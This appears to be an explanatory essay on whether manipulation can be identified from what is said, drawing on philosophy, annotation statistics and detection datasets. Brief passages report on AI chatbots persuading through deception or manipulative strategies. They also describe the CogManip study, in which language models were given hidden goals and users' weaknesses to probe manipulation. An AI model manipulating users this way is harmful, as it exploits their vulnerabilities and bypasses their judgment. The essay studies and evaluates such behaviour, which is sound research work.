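# Can manipulation be identified from what is said, or only from its effects?

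## What it takes to identify manipulation

Manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion, which offers reasons and evidence the listener can weigh, nor coercion, which uses force or the threat of it. Most people find it objectionable. Philosophers began writing papers on its meaning in the 1970s and still disagree about what distinguishes it from other kinds of influence. This disagreement matters in practice to regulators and researchers who want to detect manipulation, because the account they accept determines whether they look at the words, the speaker's aims, the listener's reasoning, or the listener's beliefs afterwards.

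*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opens with an invented case. Tonya plans to do Y. Irving wants her to do X instead, but he has failed to convince her with reasons and is unwilling to use force. Noggle lists ten tactics Irving could still try. For example, Irving could exaggerate the advantages of X and the drawbacks of Y, make Tonya feel guilty for preferring Y (a guilt trip), make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his (gaslighting), or nag her.

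Suppose a bystander has only a transcript of the conversation. They could easily spot nagging, because the repetition is on the page. To spot exaggeration, they would have to know how good X really is. "You would be letting your sister down" is a guilt trip if Tonya owes her sister nothing, but a fair reminder if she made a promise. Noggle allows that if Y is seriously immoral, making Tonya feel guilty about it may not be manipulative. And even if the transcript ends with Tonya agreeing to do X, it doesn't show why she agreed.

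### Between persuasion and coercion

In a 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave one of the earliest philosophical accounts of influence that falls between persuasion and coercion. They counted it as manipulation when a doctor makes it clear that refusing a drug would be upsetting, and the patient, intimidated but not convinced, takes it for the sake of the relationship. The patient is not forced, since he could refuse, though it would be awkward.

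But influence can lie in the middle, between argument and threat, without being manipulative. Shlomo Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, gives the examples of smiling at a clerk before asking for service and dressing smartly for a job interview. People do these things to influence somebody, yet hardly anyone would normally call them manipulative. The competing definitions are proposals about what further separates Irving's guilt trip from the smile.

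Noggle also distinguishes two questions that people conflate in everyday talk. The identification question is which influences are manipulative. The evaluation question is when manipulation is wrong, and why. Suppose Tonya is a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb, and Irving is an interrogator who plays on her feelings to find out where it is. Many people would say that he manipulates her and that he is right to do so. Whether anyone can recognise manipulation from words alone is an identification question, and its answer doesn't depend on whether Irving did wrong.

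Some philosophers doubt that describing manipulation can be cleanly separated from judging it. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, discuss the idea that manipulation is a "thick" concept, meaning that to use the word is both to describe and to evaluate, as with "kind". Against this idea they cite Allen Wood's example of a politician who silences a heckler by skilful manipulation instead of calling security, and whom people might well applaud. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Manipulation* (2025), likewise prefers to define manipulation first and judge it afterwards. The dispute matters to anyone who collects labels because, if calling something manipulation also means judging it, two readers who agree on every fact about a conversation may still label it differently because one of them sides with the speaker.

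### Evidence, attempts and success

Depending on how manipulation is defined, words may be only evidence of it, as a rash is evidence of measles, or they may be enough to identify it. In one of Sunstein's cases, a father who wants his adult child to visit mentions that he did the raising, that it was not always fun, and that he may not live much longer. All of this may be true. If manipulation consists in a certain intention, the father's words are evidence of it, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often people talk like this with that intention and how often without it. The proportion will differ between families and fraudsters, and it can fall once speakers learn which phrases reveal their intention. If manipulation consists instead in the use of certain moves, the words are enough to identify it, whatever anyone later learns about the father's motives or the child's reaction.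 A program that flags guilt trips could therefore produce the same output under both definitions, but be detecting manipulation itself under the second and only a correlate of it under the first.

Trying to manipulate someone also differs from succeeding, and philosophers have defined both. In 1978, Joel Rudinow defined *attempting* to manipulate. The political theorist Alan Ware, whose conditions Noggle (2021) sets out in *Manipulation in Politics*, required that the intervention change the target's tastes, values, choices or reasons for choosing. An attempt can be identified from the speaker and the message alone. Identifying success requires knowing whether the target changed and whether the change would have happened anyway. If Tonya does X after a guilt trip, for example, she might have come round to it without one.

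Rudinow's own example shows how little of this a transcript may contain. Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him, claiming that otherwise he will end up drunk and brawling. The admitting officer refuses. Smith then tells her he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the clinic will have to admit him. Half an hour later, policemen bring him back, report that they talked him down, and suggest keeping him overnight. The clinic admits him. A transcript of this second visit might contain only a sincere report from the police. The officer had heard the plan in advance, so she need not have acquired a false belief. Smith manipulated the policemen by changing what they believed, which Noggle calls psychological manipulation, and the officer by changing her situation, which he calls situational manipulation.

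### The message, the speaker and the audience

The four main definitions of manipulation differ over whether an investigator should look for it in the message, the speaker or the audience. If it is defined by tactics, an influence is manipulative when the message contains a recognised type of move, such as a guilt trip or false urgency, usually one from a published list or taxonomy. If it is defined by intention, the speaker must mean to move the listener by means the speaker considers faulty, such as reasons he knows to be bad. If it is defined by interference with reasoning, the influence must bypass or impair the listener's own thinking, perhaps by staying hidden. If it is defined by changed beliefs, the influence must shift what people believe away from some baseline, such as what they would have believed had they seen no message. The last two definitions both require evidence about the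 audience, the third about how people made up their minds and the fourth about what they ended up believing.

Some cases of manipulation involve no real message. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) retells a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly conspired to pay attention to him only when he stepped toward the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. A transcript of that lecture would contain only Skinner's words and would not show what the students did.

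### Labels and experiments

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to a text, in this case "manipulative" or "not manipulative". Developers usually build one by collecting many texts, having annotators label them, and adjusting the program until its labels match the annotators' labels. They then test it on texts they didn't use to adjust it. Unless the developers supply something more, the program's only input is the text, and an answer counts as correct if it matches the annotators' label.

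Those labels are worth little if the annotators cannot agree. The raw rate of agreement is a poor guide, because two people who label at random will match some of the time. A statistic called kappa corrects for this. Suppose two annotators read the same 100 messages, and each marks 20 of them as manipulative. They both mark the same 10 and both pass the same 70, so they agree on 80 messages out of 100. But two people who each picked 20 messages at random would be expected to agree on 68: 4 that both had marked (20% of 20%) and 64 that both had passed (80% of 80%). Kappa divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

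κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The large drop from 80% agreement to a kappa of 0.375 is consistent with the counts, since the two annotators disagreed on 20 of the 30 messages that at least one of them marked.

A high kappa shows that annotators apply a label consistently, but not that they apply it correctly. If a researcher tells annotators to mark every guilt trip as manipulative, they may agree very well, but their agreement won't show whether the father in Sunstein's example manipulates his child.

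Labels of this kind describe messages. To find out how a message affects people, researchers run randomised experiments. They assign people by chance to see different things, so the groups differ on average only in what they saw, and researchers can attribute a later difference between the groups to that. Companies do this routinely in A/B tests. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) explains that these tests usually distribute two versions of a design to users at random.

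Sunstein begins his book with an experiment in which Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week in 2012, showing some users fewer posts with positive words and others fewer posts with negative words. Each group then wrote fewer posts of the kind it had been shown less often. This is good evidence that the altered feeds had an effect, but a comparison between groups doesn't show which users' moods the feeds changed. Nor does the effect alone make the influence manipulative. Friends' bad news makes people gloomy every day without anyone manipulating them, and the alarm over the experiment had much to do with who was arranging the news and how.

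### Doing without a definition

Noggle's examples of manipulation included Skinner's students, Satan tempting the fasting Christ with bread, and an adult who sulks until his friend gives in. He wondered what, if anything, united such cases. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that no set of conditions does, because the word "manipulation" has "combinatorial vagueness", which Jongepier and Klenk trace to the philosopher William Alston. Many conditions bear on whether the word applies, but there is no sharp line between the combinations that are enough and those that are not. Ackerman's conditions include deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, playing on non-rational impulses and inhibiting rational deliberation. None of them is necessary or sufficient on its own.

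Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation: The Anatomy*, works this out in more detail. He treats manipulation as a cluster concept with ten criteria:

- the kind of intention behind the influence
- the intensity of that intention
- getting into the target's head
- exploiting a psychological vulnerability
- bypassing or subverting rational control
- a lack of transparency
- the effect on the target
- whether the influencer acts for his own sake
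- making the target a pawn in a grand plan
- how little influence people would expect in that setting to begin with

A case need not meet any particular one of these criteria, but the more it meets, the closer it is to the prototype. Which combinations count as manipulation depends on how people perceive them. Cohen (2025) argues in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* that as the features of an ordinary influence gradually change, it reaches a threshold where people start to see it as operating a person like a machine.

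If Cohen is right, a detector should report a degree of resemblance rather than a yes-or-no label. Most of his ten criteria concern the speaker, the target or the setting, and hardly any concern the wording, so a program given only the text would have to infer most of them. Some disagreement among annotators would also be expected, because a cluster concept has borderline cases. If the concept had a sharp definition, a kappa of 0.375 would suggest that somebody was making mistakes or that the instructions were bad. Human perception would also help determine what the word "manipulation" covers, as well as being evidence of manipulation, so it would matter whose perception is used. Jongepier and Klenk warn that philosophers' intuitions about the concept may be peculiar to rich, educated, Western societies. A panel of annotators from a single country could have the same problem.

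Cardiff University's post objects to "laundry list" theories, on which manipulation is any influence that meets some or all of a list of criteria. Such a list doesn't explain why its members belong together, and it can give conflicting advice, as when making an influence transparent makes it harder to prevent harm. This objection seems right about a bare checklist. Cohen partly answers it with the image of operating a machine, which is meant to unite the cases, but that image would be hard to turn into instructions for annotators.

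Other writers leave open whether a definition exists and argue that much can be settled without one. Sophie Gibert (2023) thinks this is true of important moral questions about manipulation. On her view, when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it infringes some other right. In *How philosophy might contribute*, Anne Barnhill (2022) advises that when someone calls an online influence manipulative, philosophers should ask which feature prompted the charge rather than adjudicate the word. They can ask whether the influence is covert, whether it includes false claims or true ones that mislead, whether it plays on a psychological weakness, and whether it provokes inappropriate emotions, and who judges them inappropriate.

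One of Barnhill's examples is Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, which contacted potential supporters with his positions on the issues each of them cared about most. Even if every message was true and informative, whether this was manipulation depends on which account of manipulation one accepts, and people who share an account can still disagree about how much of a candidate's platform a voter ought to consider. Barnhill would rather argue directly about the selective picture of the platform that voters received. She also worries that a tidy definition would exclude relevant cases. If manipulation had to be covert, an advertisement that openly stoked racist fears would be left out of the inquiry, although it may be exactly what people were complaining about.

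Sunstein doubts that a single definition can cover all manipulation, and he offers two of his own. He also proposes a legal right against manipulation. Noggle reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Sunstein thinks an approximate definition is enough for this purpose, provided it picks out the forms of manipulation that a government should regulate.

The pragmatic approach replaces one general test for manipulation with several narrow ones, each with its own evidence. In another of Sunstein's cases, a beach hotel advertises rooms at $200 a night and leaves out $90 a night in compulsory fees. An official can check the advertised price against the bill. To find out whether a message exploits a weakness, the official would need to know whom it reached and what they were like. Separate results are more useful to someone who has to act on them, but they do not give an overall measure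 of manipulation. If a platform published counts of false claims, covert sponsors and appeals to fear, readers would still need a rule for combining them to say how much manipulation it hosts, and choosing that rule would reopen the dispute over the definition.

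## Manipulation defined by recognisable tactics

People recognise guilt trips, emotional blackmail and fake deadlines without needing a theory of manipulation. Noggle points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that many of the tactics in his examples have everyday names, such as "negging" for making someone feel bad about herself and then offering the choice the manipulator wants as the cure. Someone who complains of a guilt trip can usually point to the sentence they mean. Under the tactics definition, which builds on this ability, a message is manipulative if it contains a recognised tactic.

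Other people can check a label that names a tactic. If one reader says that a speaker threatens to end a friendship, a second reader can look for the threat, whereas an accusation of bad intentions gives the second reader little to examine. *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection* (2019), which reports on a competition to detect propaganda in news articles, similarly argues that intent is hard to prove but that researchers can search an article for specific techniques. A program that does this can also show users why it flagged the article.

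A moderator can also find a tactic before the message has influenced anyone. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), many of whom worked at Google DeepMind, recommend screening how an AI system persuades people as well as the results. In their example, a chatbot persuades users to count calories, which may help one user reach a healthy weight but harm another who is already underweight. The developer can't easily foresee which will happen, but can check whether the chatbot exploited a bias or misrepresented the facts. El-Sayed and colleagues also think people agree more readily that such methods are harmful than that a particular outcome is.

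*A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that already lets some readers screen text this way. It highlights sentences in which a classifier has detected any of 23 persuasion techniques, and a slider sets the minimum classifier confidence for highlighting.

### Three lists of tactics

To apply the definition consistently, researchers need a taxonomy of tactics, and they have to decide which ones to include. Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues (2020), in *SemEval-2020 Task 11*, found that one scholar had considered seven propaganda techniques, another at least 24, and Wikipedia 67. They were preparing a shared task, a competition in which research teams build programs for the same problem and test them on the same data. They kept only techniques that occur in journalism and that annotators can judge from the article alone.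 This ruled out card stacking, because an annotator would have to compare several sources to detect it.

The annotators worked with 18 techniques, which the organisers later reduced to 14 because programs learn poorly from rare categories. For example, straw man, red herring and whataboutism became a single category, since each diverts attention from the actual argument. Six professional annotators labelled 8,981 passages in 536 news articles. Two of them read each article independently, then met a third person to settle doubtful cases. The most common label by far was loaded language, meaning words with strong emotional implications.

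The *MentalManip* taxonomy (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is designed for private conversation and has 11 techniques: denial, evasion, feigning innocence, rationalisation, playing the victim, playing the servant, shaming or belittlement, intimidation, brandishing anger, accusation, and persuasion or seduction. Annotators label the target as well as the message, using five vulnerabilities that a manipulator may exploit: over-responsibility, over-intellectualisation, naivety, low self-esteem and dependency.

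El-Sayed and colleagues drew up a broader list from a literature review and workshops with academics. They describe six mechanisms by which an AI system can persuade: trust and rapport, anthropomorphism (seeming human), personalisation, deception, manipulative strategies, and changes to how choices are presented. Under each they list features, such as flattery or gaslighting. They don't consider every mechanism manipulative; personalisation carries little risk in itself, because a chatbot may choose honest reasons that matter to the user. They rank deception and manipulative strategies as the most harmful. The list is a guide for developers, who could use it to instruct or train classifiers, but it doesn't come with labelled texts.

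| | SemEval 2020 | MentalManip | El-Sayed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for | News articles | Conversations between two people | Text generated by AI |
| Categories | 14 techniques | 11 techniques, 5 vulnerabilities | 6 mechanisms, each with several features |
| What receives the label | A passage | A whole dialogue | An output or a feature of the system |
| Where a guilt trip fits | No category of its own | Accusation or shaming | Stimulation of negative emotions |
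| Where a false deadline fits | No category of its own | No category of its own | No category of its own |

### Labelling one message

Suppose a man texts his sister: "After everything I've done for you, I can't believe you're hesitating. They need the deposit by midnight. If you cared about this family, you'd send it now."

Annotators using the SemEval list would first mark passages. The list suits newspapers better than exchanges between relatives. They might pass over the first sentence because the list has no category for guilt, and they would probably leave the deadline unmarked too. One annotator might mark the last sentence as a black-and-white fallacy, since it leaves the sister only two options, paying or not caring. The other might choose flag-waving, which covers appeals to strong feeling about any group, if he thinks a family counts as a group. They would then discuss the disagreement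 with the consolidator and agree on a label.

Under Wang and colleagues' procedure, three annotators would first decide whether the message is manipulative. Suppose two say yes. Those two can each choose up to three techniques, and both choose shaming, while only one chooses accusation. They then decide whether the message has a victim and which of her vulnerabilities it targets. Over-responsibility is the obvious choice, although they know nothing about the sister except how her brother talks to her. The message would be recorded as manipulative, by majority vote, with shaming as the technique, because a technique needs two votes. Wang and colleagues also made a stricter version of their dataset, which would exclude this message because it keeps only unanimous verdicts.

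El-Sayed and colleagues' list would apply if the brother had asked a chatbot to write the text, since they include AI-written messages that people send unchanged. A reviewer could classify the text's first and last sentences as guilt appeals. The deadline is harder to classify. The nearest entry is fearmongering, which they define as exaggerating or fabricating dangers, but the text doesn't show whether the brother made the deadline up or a landlord really needs the deposit by midnight.

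### How well annotators agree on tactics

Disagreements like the one over flag-waving are common. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) reports the annotators' initial agreement on the original propaganda corpus, measured by gamma, a statistic that also accounts for whether they marked the same stretch of words. Gamma was 0.30 to 0.34 for the passages alone and 0.24 to 0.28 when the techniques also had to match. After the meetings with a consolidator, it rose to between 0.39 and 0.74 for passages with techniques. But the later figures compare each annotator with the final labels, which the annotators had helped to produce, so they are weaker evidence of whether two new readers would agree.

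The same caution applies to more recent work. *ProBel* (2026), which uses 23 techniques, reports agreement of 0.535 between individual annotators and the consolidated labels for English. *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Memes* (2021) reports an average of 0.77 on a different statistic, but one of its three annotators scored only 0.56. The techniques also take longer to learn than the everyday examples suggest, and *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (2019), which introduced the 18-technique corpus, advises against using crowdworkers for this reason.

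People may agree more on whether a text is propaganda than on the tactics that are supposed to justify that verdict. *When Agents Persuade* reports kappas of 0.81 and 0.85 for pairs of annotators who judged whether 200 articles were propaganda. These figures are not directly comparable with gamma, because annotators giving a yes-or-no verdict don't have to agree on where a tactic starts and ends in the text. Still, they raise the possibility that readers form an overall impression first and look for tactics afterwards, in which case the list of tactics would not explain how they recognise propaganda.

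Programs have trouble naming techniques too. Researchers usually score them with F1, which combines precision (the share of the program's flags that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases it finds) and has a maximum of 1. The classifier in the browser tool scored about 0.42 with all techniques pooled, but only 0.24 with each technique weighted equally, so it does much worse on rare ones. Simple baseline programs in *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026) scored between 0.04 and 0.19 on the equal-weight measure. The paper includes them to show how difficult the task is, and better programs would score higher. Common techniques with distinctive wording are easier to detect. *When Agents Persuade* describes its own detectors as reliable for five techniques, including loaded language and name-calling, but drops a sixth, doubt, because of low agreement.

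### From film scripts to web videos

A classifier could judge whether a conversation is manipulative without identifying the techniques used. Wang and colleagues tested this on 4,000 film dialogues, selected partly by searching for 175 phrases common in manipulative talk. Three of 17 student annotators read each dialogue. Their agreement on whether it was manipulative had a kappa of 0.596, which is usually considered moderate.

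Wang and colleagues define mental manipulation as using language to influence, alter or control someone's psychological state or perception "for the manipulator's benefit". The annotators saw only the words, with the characters' names replaced by "Person1" and "Person2", so they had to guess who stood to benefit. Even this list of tactics therefore depends partly on inferring what the speaker wanted.

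The language models of the time often labelled non-manipulative dialogues as manipulative. GPT-4 Turbo flagged 312 of the 899 dialogues that all three annotators had considered non-manipulative, and the much smaller Llama-2-7B flagged 895. Wang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 tended to mistake profanity and other rudeness for manipulation. About 69% of the dialogues on which the annotators agreed were manipulative, so a program that always answered "manipulative" would have been right that often. GPT-4 Turbo was right 66% of the time without examples and 72% with three examples in its instructions.

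Those models are long out of date, and film characters don't talk like ordinary people. In *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore built ReaMent, a set of 5,000 dialogues from unscripted web videos. They hired only annotators who had matched at least 85% of the unanimous labels on 100 MentalManip dialogues. Even so, the annotators' kappa on the new dialogues was just 0.52.

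*CLAIM* (Sheshanarayana, Magar and colleagues, 2025) studies manipulation in courtrooms. Its dataset, LegalCon, has 1,063 dialogues, some from the US Supreme Court and some from staged television shows such as *The People's Court*. The four researchers labelled the dialogues themselves. On a sample of 100, as with propaganda, they agreed more on whether there was manipulation (0.68) than on which techniques the manipulator used (0.41). Their system detected manipulation with 73% accuracy.

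Gao and colleagues reached the highest accuracy of any system they compared on all three datasets. They used a large language model to write extra training dialogues and explanations of the labels, then trained small models on them. Their published counts of right and wrong answers also show how often the best small model flagged harmless dialogues:

| Dataset | Best accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "manipulative" | Non-manipulative dialogues wrongly flagged |
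|---|---|---|---|
| MentalManip | 78.6% | 69.1% | 84 of 180 |
| ReaMent | 81.2% | 70.3% | 46 of 199 |
| LegalCon | 91.3% | 61.1% | 17 of 81 |

The most accurate model on MentalManip flagged nearly half of the non-manipulative dialogues as manipulative, a higher proportion than GPT-4 Turbo did. It was more accurate overall because it caught about 90% of the manipulative dialogues, which were much more numerous. Without special training for the task, GPT-5 Chat scored 70.9% on ReaMent, barely better than always answering "manipulative". Newer general models may well do better. The LegalCon result is strong, but a program could raise its score there by telling television transcripts from Supreme Court ones, if the annotators found manipulation more often in one type than in the other.

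Recent work also looks for manipulation by AI systems. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had 13 language models talk to a simulated user in 1,000 scenarios. Each model received a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses. Another language model then scored every dialogue from 0 to 10 on 15 strategies, such as false urgency and emotional blackmail. People also scored 1,680 of the dialogues. After the researchers adjusted for some scorers being harsher than others, the AI and human totals correlated at 0.459.

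Yue and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the AI judge is reliable, which seems too generous. A correlation of 0.459 means that one set of scores accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other (0.459² ≈ 0.21). The result is very unlikely to be due to chance, but with 1,680 dialogues the same would be true of even a weak correlation. The judges also read the private reasoning that each model wrote before it spoke, which a moderator who saw only the conversation would not have.

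### Leaving out the disputed cases

Gao and colleagues tested their programs only on dialogues that all the annotators had labelled the same way. This left 3,355 of the 5,000 dialogues in ReaMent. Leaving out the disputed dialogues makes the test easier, but it is reasonable because if three careful readers can't agree on a dialogue, it is unclear what it would mean for a program to get it wrong.

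Wang and colleagues' results suggest how much easier the unanimous dialogues are to classify. With examples in its instructions, GPT-4 Turbo correctly classified 72.4% of test dialogues from the unanimous set of 2,915, and 67.2% of those from the full set of 4,000, where the majority decided the label. If those rates held across each set, the model would get about 2,110 unanimous dialogues right and about 2,688 altogether. That leaves 578 correct answers for the 1,085 disputed dialogues, or 53%, little better than tossing a coin. The estimate is rough because the two tests used different samples.

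The best ReaMent score of 81.2% likewise covers only the two thirds of dialogues on which all three readers agreed. If the same program were right on half of the others, its accuracy on all 5,000 would be about 71%. A platform that screens real messages can't leave out the disputed ones, because it doesn't know in advance which those are. If Cohen is right that manipulation is a cluster concept, the discarded dialogues may also include many genuine borderline cases, and a program tested without them could seem to have found a sharp line between manipulation and other speech.

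### Warranted fear, guilt and urgency

Better labels and programs would not help if a message could contain the tactic without being manipulative. Da San Martino and colleagues define an appeal to fear as seeking support for an idea by instilling anxiety or panic about an alternative. A cigarette packet with a photograph of a diseased lung fits this definition, since it promotes not smoking by making people anxious about smoking. The definition applies whether or not the danger is real. Some people may think the picture is manipulative, but they would need a reason beyond its use of fear, because smoking does cause lung disease and fear is a reasonable response to it.

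Guilt can also be warranted, as when Tonya has made her sister a promise. El-Sayed and colleagues cite evidence that guilt makes people more likely to comply, but it could do so whether or not it is deserved. Similarly, a flood warning such as "The river will reach your street within the hour, so leave now" puts the listener under extreme time pressure, which is appropriate.

A careful taxonomy can exclude these cases by including a standard in its definition of a tactic. Yue and colleagues define false urgency as creating "groundless panic" about time limits, scarcity or missed opportunities, which exempts the flood warning. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of fearmongering likewise exempts an accurate warning on a cigarette packet. These definitions work better, but they require an annotator to know about the river or the risks of smoking, information the text may not contain.

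Da San Martino and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by choosing techniques that can be identified without outside information, but they didn't entirely succeed. One of the techniques they chose is exaggeration or minimisation, which includes making something seem smaller than it is. Their example is Donald Trump's statement that the coronavirus risk to Americans "remains very low". An annotator can't tell whether that minimises the risk without knowing roughly how large the risk was.

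A defender of the tactics view could accept that the facts matter and include them in the definition of a tactic. False urgency, for example, would be an urgent message about a deadline that doesn't exist. This definition is reasonable, but it makes screening messages by their wording much less promising. A platform could instead flag every urgent message and have someone check the deadlines. That could be useful, but the wording would then be only evidence of manipulation, and genuine flood warnings would be wrongly flagged.

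### The dispute over fingerprints

Misinformation researchers have had a similar argument about whether misleading content has recognisable features. In his book *Foolproof*, the Cambridge psychologist Sander van der Linden argues that misinformation on any subject tends to use the same six techniques, which he abbreviates as DEPICT: discrediting, emotion, polarisation, impersonation, conspiracy and trolling. His group calls them the "six degrees of manipulation", according to *Book Review* from Gavi, the international vaccine alliance. If he is right, people could learn the techniques once and then recognise misleading messages on topics they know nothing about.

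The philosopher Daniel Williams, reviewing the book in Boston Review, calls this idea "radically implausible". He argues that a claim's truth depends on the world, so nobody can find out whether fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election by examining the wording of the claim. He also argues that legitimate communication uses the same techniques. Reliable newspapers discredit people, and *Foolproof* itself tries to discredit those who spread misinformation. Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech is intensely emotional. Van der Linden defines polarisation as an attempt to move people away from the political centre, a definition that covers most feminist and anti-racist movements. Some conspiracies are real, such as the one among senior Catholic clergy to cover up child abuse.

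Da San Martino and colleagues use a passage from the same King speech to illustrate repetition, one of their 14 propaganda techniques. A program that learned the technique well should therefore flag the speech. The flag is harmless if readers take it to mean only that the speech uses repetition, but not if they take it to mean that King was manipulating his audience.

Williams also argues that fingerprints would be missing in the cases where they matter most. Cherry-picking is a very effective way to mislead people because each story can be true and the audience doesn't see the selection. El-Sayed and colleagues include cherry-picking in their taxonomy, but to find it in a message, a reader would have to know what the writer left out.

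These examples show that a message can use the techniques without being misleading, but the techniques may still be useful clues. If misleading articles use emotional language more often than reliable ones, emotional language is some evidence that an article is misleading, even though King used it too. How likely such an article is to be misleading also depends on how common misleading articles are, and Williams thinks they make up a very small share of what most people read.

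Williams's argument is also about truth, but manipulation doesn't require falsehood. The ageing father in Sunstein's example may say only true things and still manipulate his child. Someone who defines manipulation by its tactics could reply that readers can see the emotional pressure in the father's words whether or not his claims are accurate. This reply works for tactics such as nagging. But a version of Williams's objection still applies to guilt trips and false urgency, because whether guilt is deserved or a deadline is real also depends on facts outside the text.

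### Training people to spot techniques

Van der Linden and his colleagues have tested their view by training people. In their online game *Bad News*, players run a fake news operation and earn badges for mastering the six techniques. The researchers typically ask people to rate the reliability of headlines before and after playing, and van der Linden reports that players become significantly better at it. Williams worries that people who learn to suspect manipulation through such training may also dismiss reliable sources that contradict their beliefs.

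Testing this worry takes care, because better judgment and greater suspicion can produce similar results. Signal detection theory separates them. In its standard model, each headline arouses some degree of suspicion in the reader, who calls it false if the suspicion passes a threshold. Unreliable headlines arouse more suspicion on average than reliable ones, but the two groups overlap. Training could improve readers' judgment by moving the groups further apart, or it could just lower the threshold, so that readers call more headlines of both kinds false.

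Suppose suspicion follows a bell curve in each group of headlines, and the groups' averages are one standard deviation apart. A trusting reader with a high threshold might call 16% of the unreliable headlines false and 2% of the reliable ones. If he lowers the threshold by one standard deviation, the figures become 50% and 16%. He has only become more suspicious, but the gap between the figures has grown from 14 points to 34, which could be mistaken for a much better ability to tell the headlines apart. The psychologist Philip Higham warns that researchers who compare average ratings can make this mistake. He recommends measures that take every possible threshold into account.

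In February 2026, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, including van der Linden, published *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, a reanalysis of 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos improved people's ability to distinguish reliable from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious or more credulous overall. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, describes this as a direct rebuttal to an earlier reanalysis of only eight studies. The matter isn't settled, since other pooled analyses that measure judgment and suspicion separately have found more suspicion and no better judgment.

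If Simchon and colleagues are right, technique training need not cause the general distrust that Williams fears, and the techniques are useful clues to at least some kinds of misleading news. But the participants were judging whether news was reliable, and they could get better at that without learning to tell a guilt trip from a fair reminder. To test whether people can tell the two apart, researchers would need pairs of messages with the same wording but different facts, such as a real deadline and an invented one. People who saw only the wording could do no better than chance, however well they had learned the techniques.

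## Manipulation defined by the speaker's intention

Someone who phones the landlord can tell a real deadline from an invented one, even if the two text messages are identical. But sometimes the facts are the same too. Suppose Dana is about to fly to Lisbon, and two friends, Ana and Ben, each write to her, "Did you see there have been three plane crashes this month?" The crashes did happen. Ana is terrified of flying and thinks Dana should be too. Ben knows that flying is very safe, but he wants Dana at his birthday party and hopes to frighten her into staying. Most people would say that Ben is trying to manipulate Dana and that Ana isn't. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar case to show that people can manipulate with true statements.

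Under the intention definition, Ben's message is manipulative because of what he is trying to do to Dana and how. Philosophers who define manipulation by the speaker's state of mind disagree about how much the speaker must have in mind.

### From bad reasons to carelessness

Claudia Mills, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, wrote in 1995 that a manipulator must offer bad reasons disguised as good ones and know that they are bad. Ben fits this description, since he doesn't think three crashes are a good reason to stay at home.

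Noggle proposed a wider account a year later in *Manipulative Actions*, although he has since developed a different one based on mistakes. He compared beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings. A belief should be true and relevant, a desire should match what the person thinks she has most reason to do, and an emotion should suit the situation. Noggle held that someone acts manipulatively when they try to move one of these levers away from its ideal setting. He thought Mills's account missed cases in which nobody offers reasons. For example, Hansel and Gretel have agreed to take turns choosing a restaurant, and Hansel sulks when it is Gretel's turn. Gretel already knows what he wants to eat, so he isn't trying to persuade her of anything. He wants sympathy to make her give his preference more weight than he thinks it deserves.

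Noggle considered defining the ideal settings by an objective standard, the target's own standard or the speaker's standard, and he chose the speaker's. One reason was the parallel with lying, since a person who asserts what he believes to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true. His other reason was that people need to be able to tell when they are breaking a rule against manipulation. They can know whether they are trying to lead someone astray even when they can't know what is true or appropriate.

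On Noggle's account, a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear isn't manipulating anyone, because he believes the fear is justified. A "pretend" racist who gives the same speech to win votes is manipulating his audience. Noggle wasn't defending the sincere racist, whose conduct he thought might be even worse. On his account, a child who sulks because she truly believes that her wishes matter more than other people's isn't manipulating anyone either.

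Marcia Baron sets a weaker condition than Mills. She thinks it is enough to aim to get someone to do what one wants while being reckless about the means, even if one is unaware of that aim. A salesman who says whatever closes the sale could therefore manipulate his customers without considering whether the reasons he gives them are good. Mills's definition would not cover him, because he doesn't know that the reasons are bad.

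Kate Manne goes further with the example of Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives she feels don't pay her enough attention. The gifts make the relatives feel guilty. In Manne's telling, Joan seems to be manipulating them without consciously intending to make them feel guilty, and Manne later suggests that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to. The example would still be awkward for Noggle's 1996 account if Joan did intend the guilt, because she might think her relatives deserved to feel it, in which case she would resemble the sulking child.

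Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, defines manipulation by the lack of a good intention rather than the presence of a bad one. A manipulator chooses a method because it works and not, as a persuader would, because it will help the listener see what reasons she has. One of Klenk's examples is a politician who doesn't care about the environment but gives voters good arguments for protecting it, because she has noticed that these win votes. Klenk thinks she manipulates the voters, even though it is hard to say that she is trying to give them faulty beliefs when her arguments are sound and they are right to accept them.

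He states the account as two conditions that a speaker must meet to avoid manipulating:

- If the method had not revealed reasons to the listener, the speaker would have chosen a different one.
- Whatever method the speaker had chosen, it would have revealed reasons to the listener.

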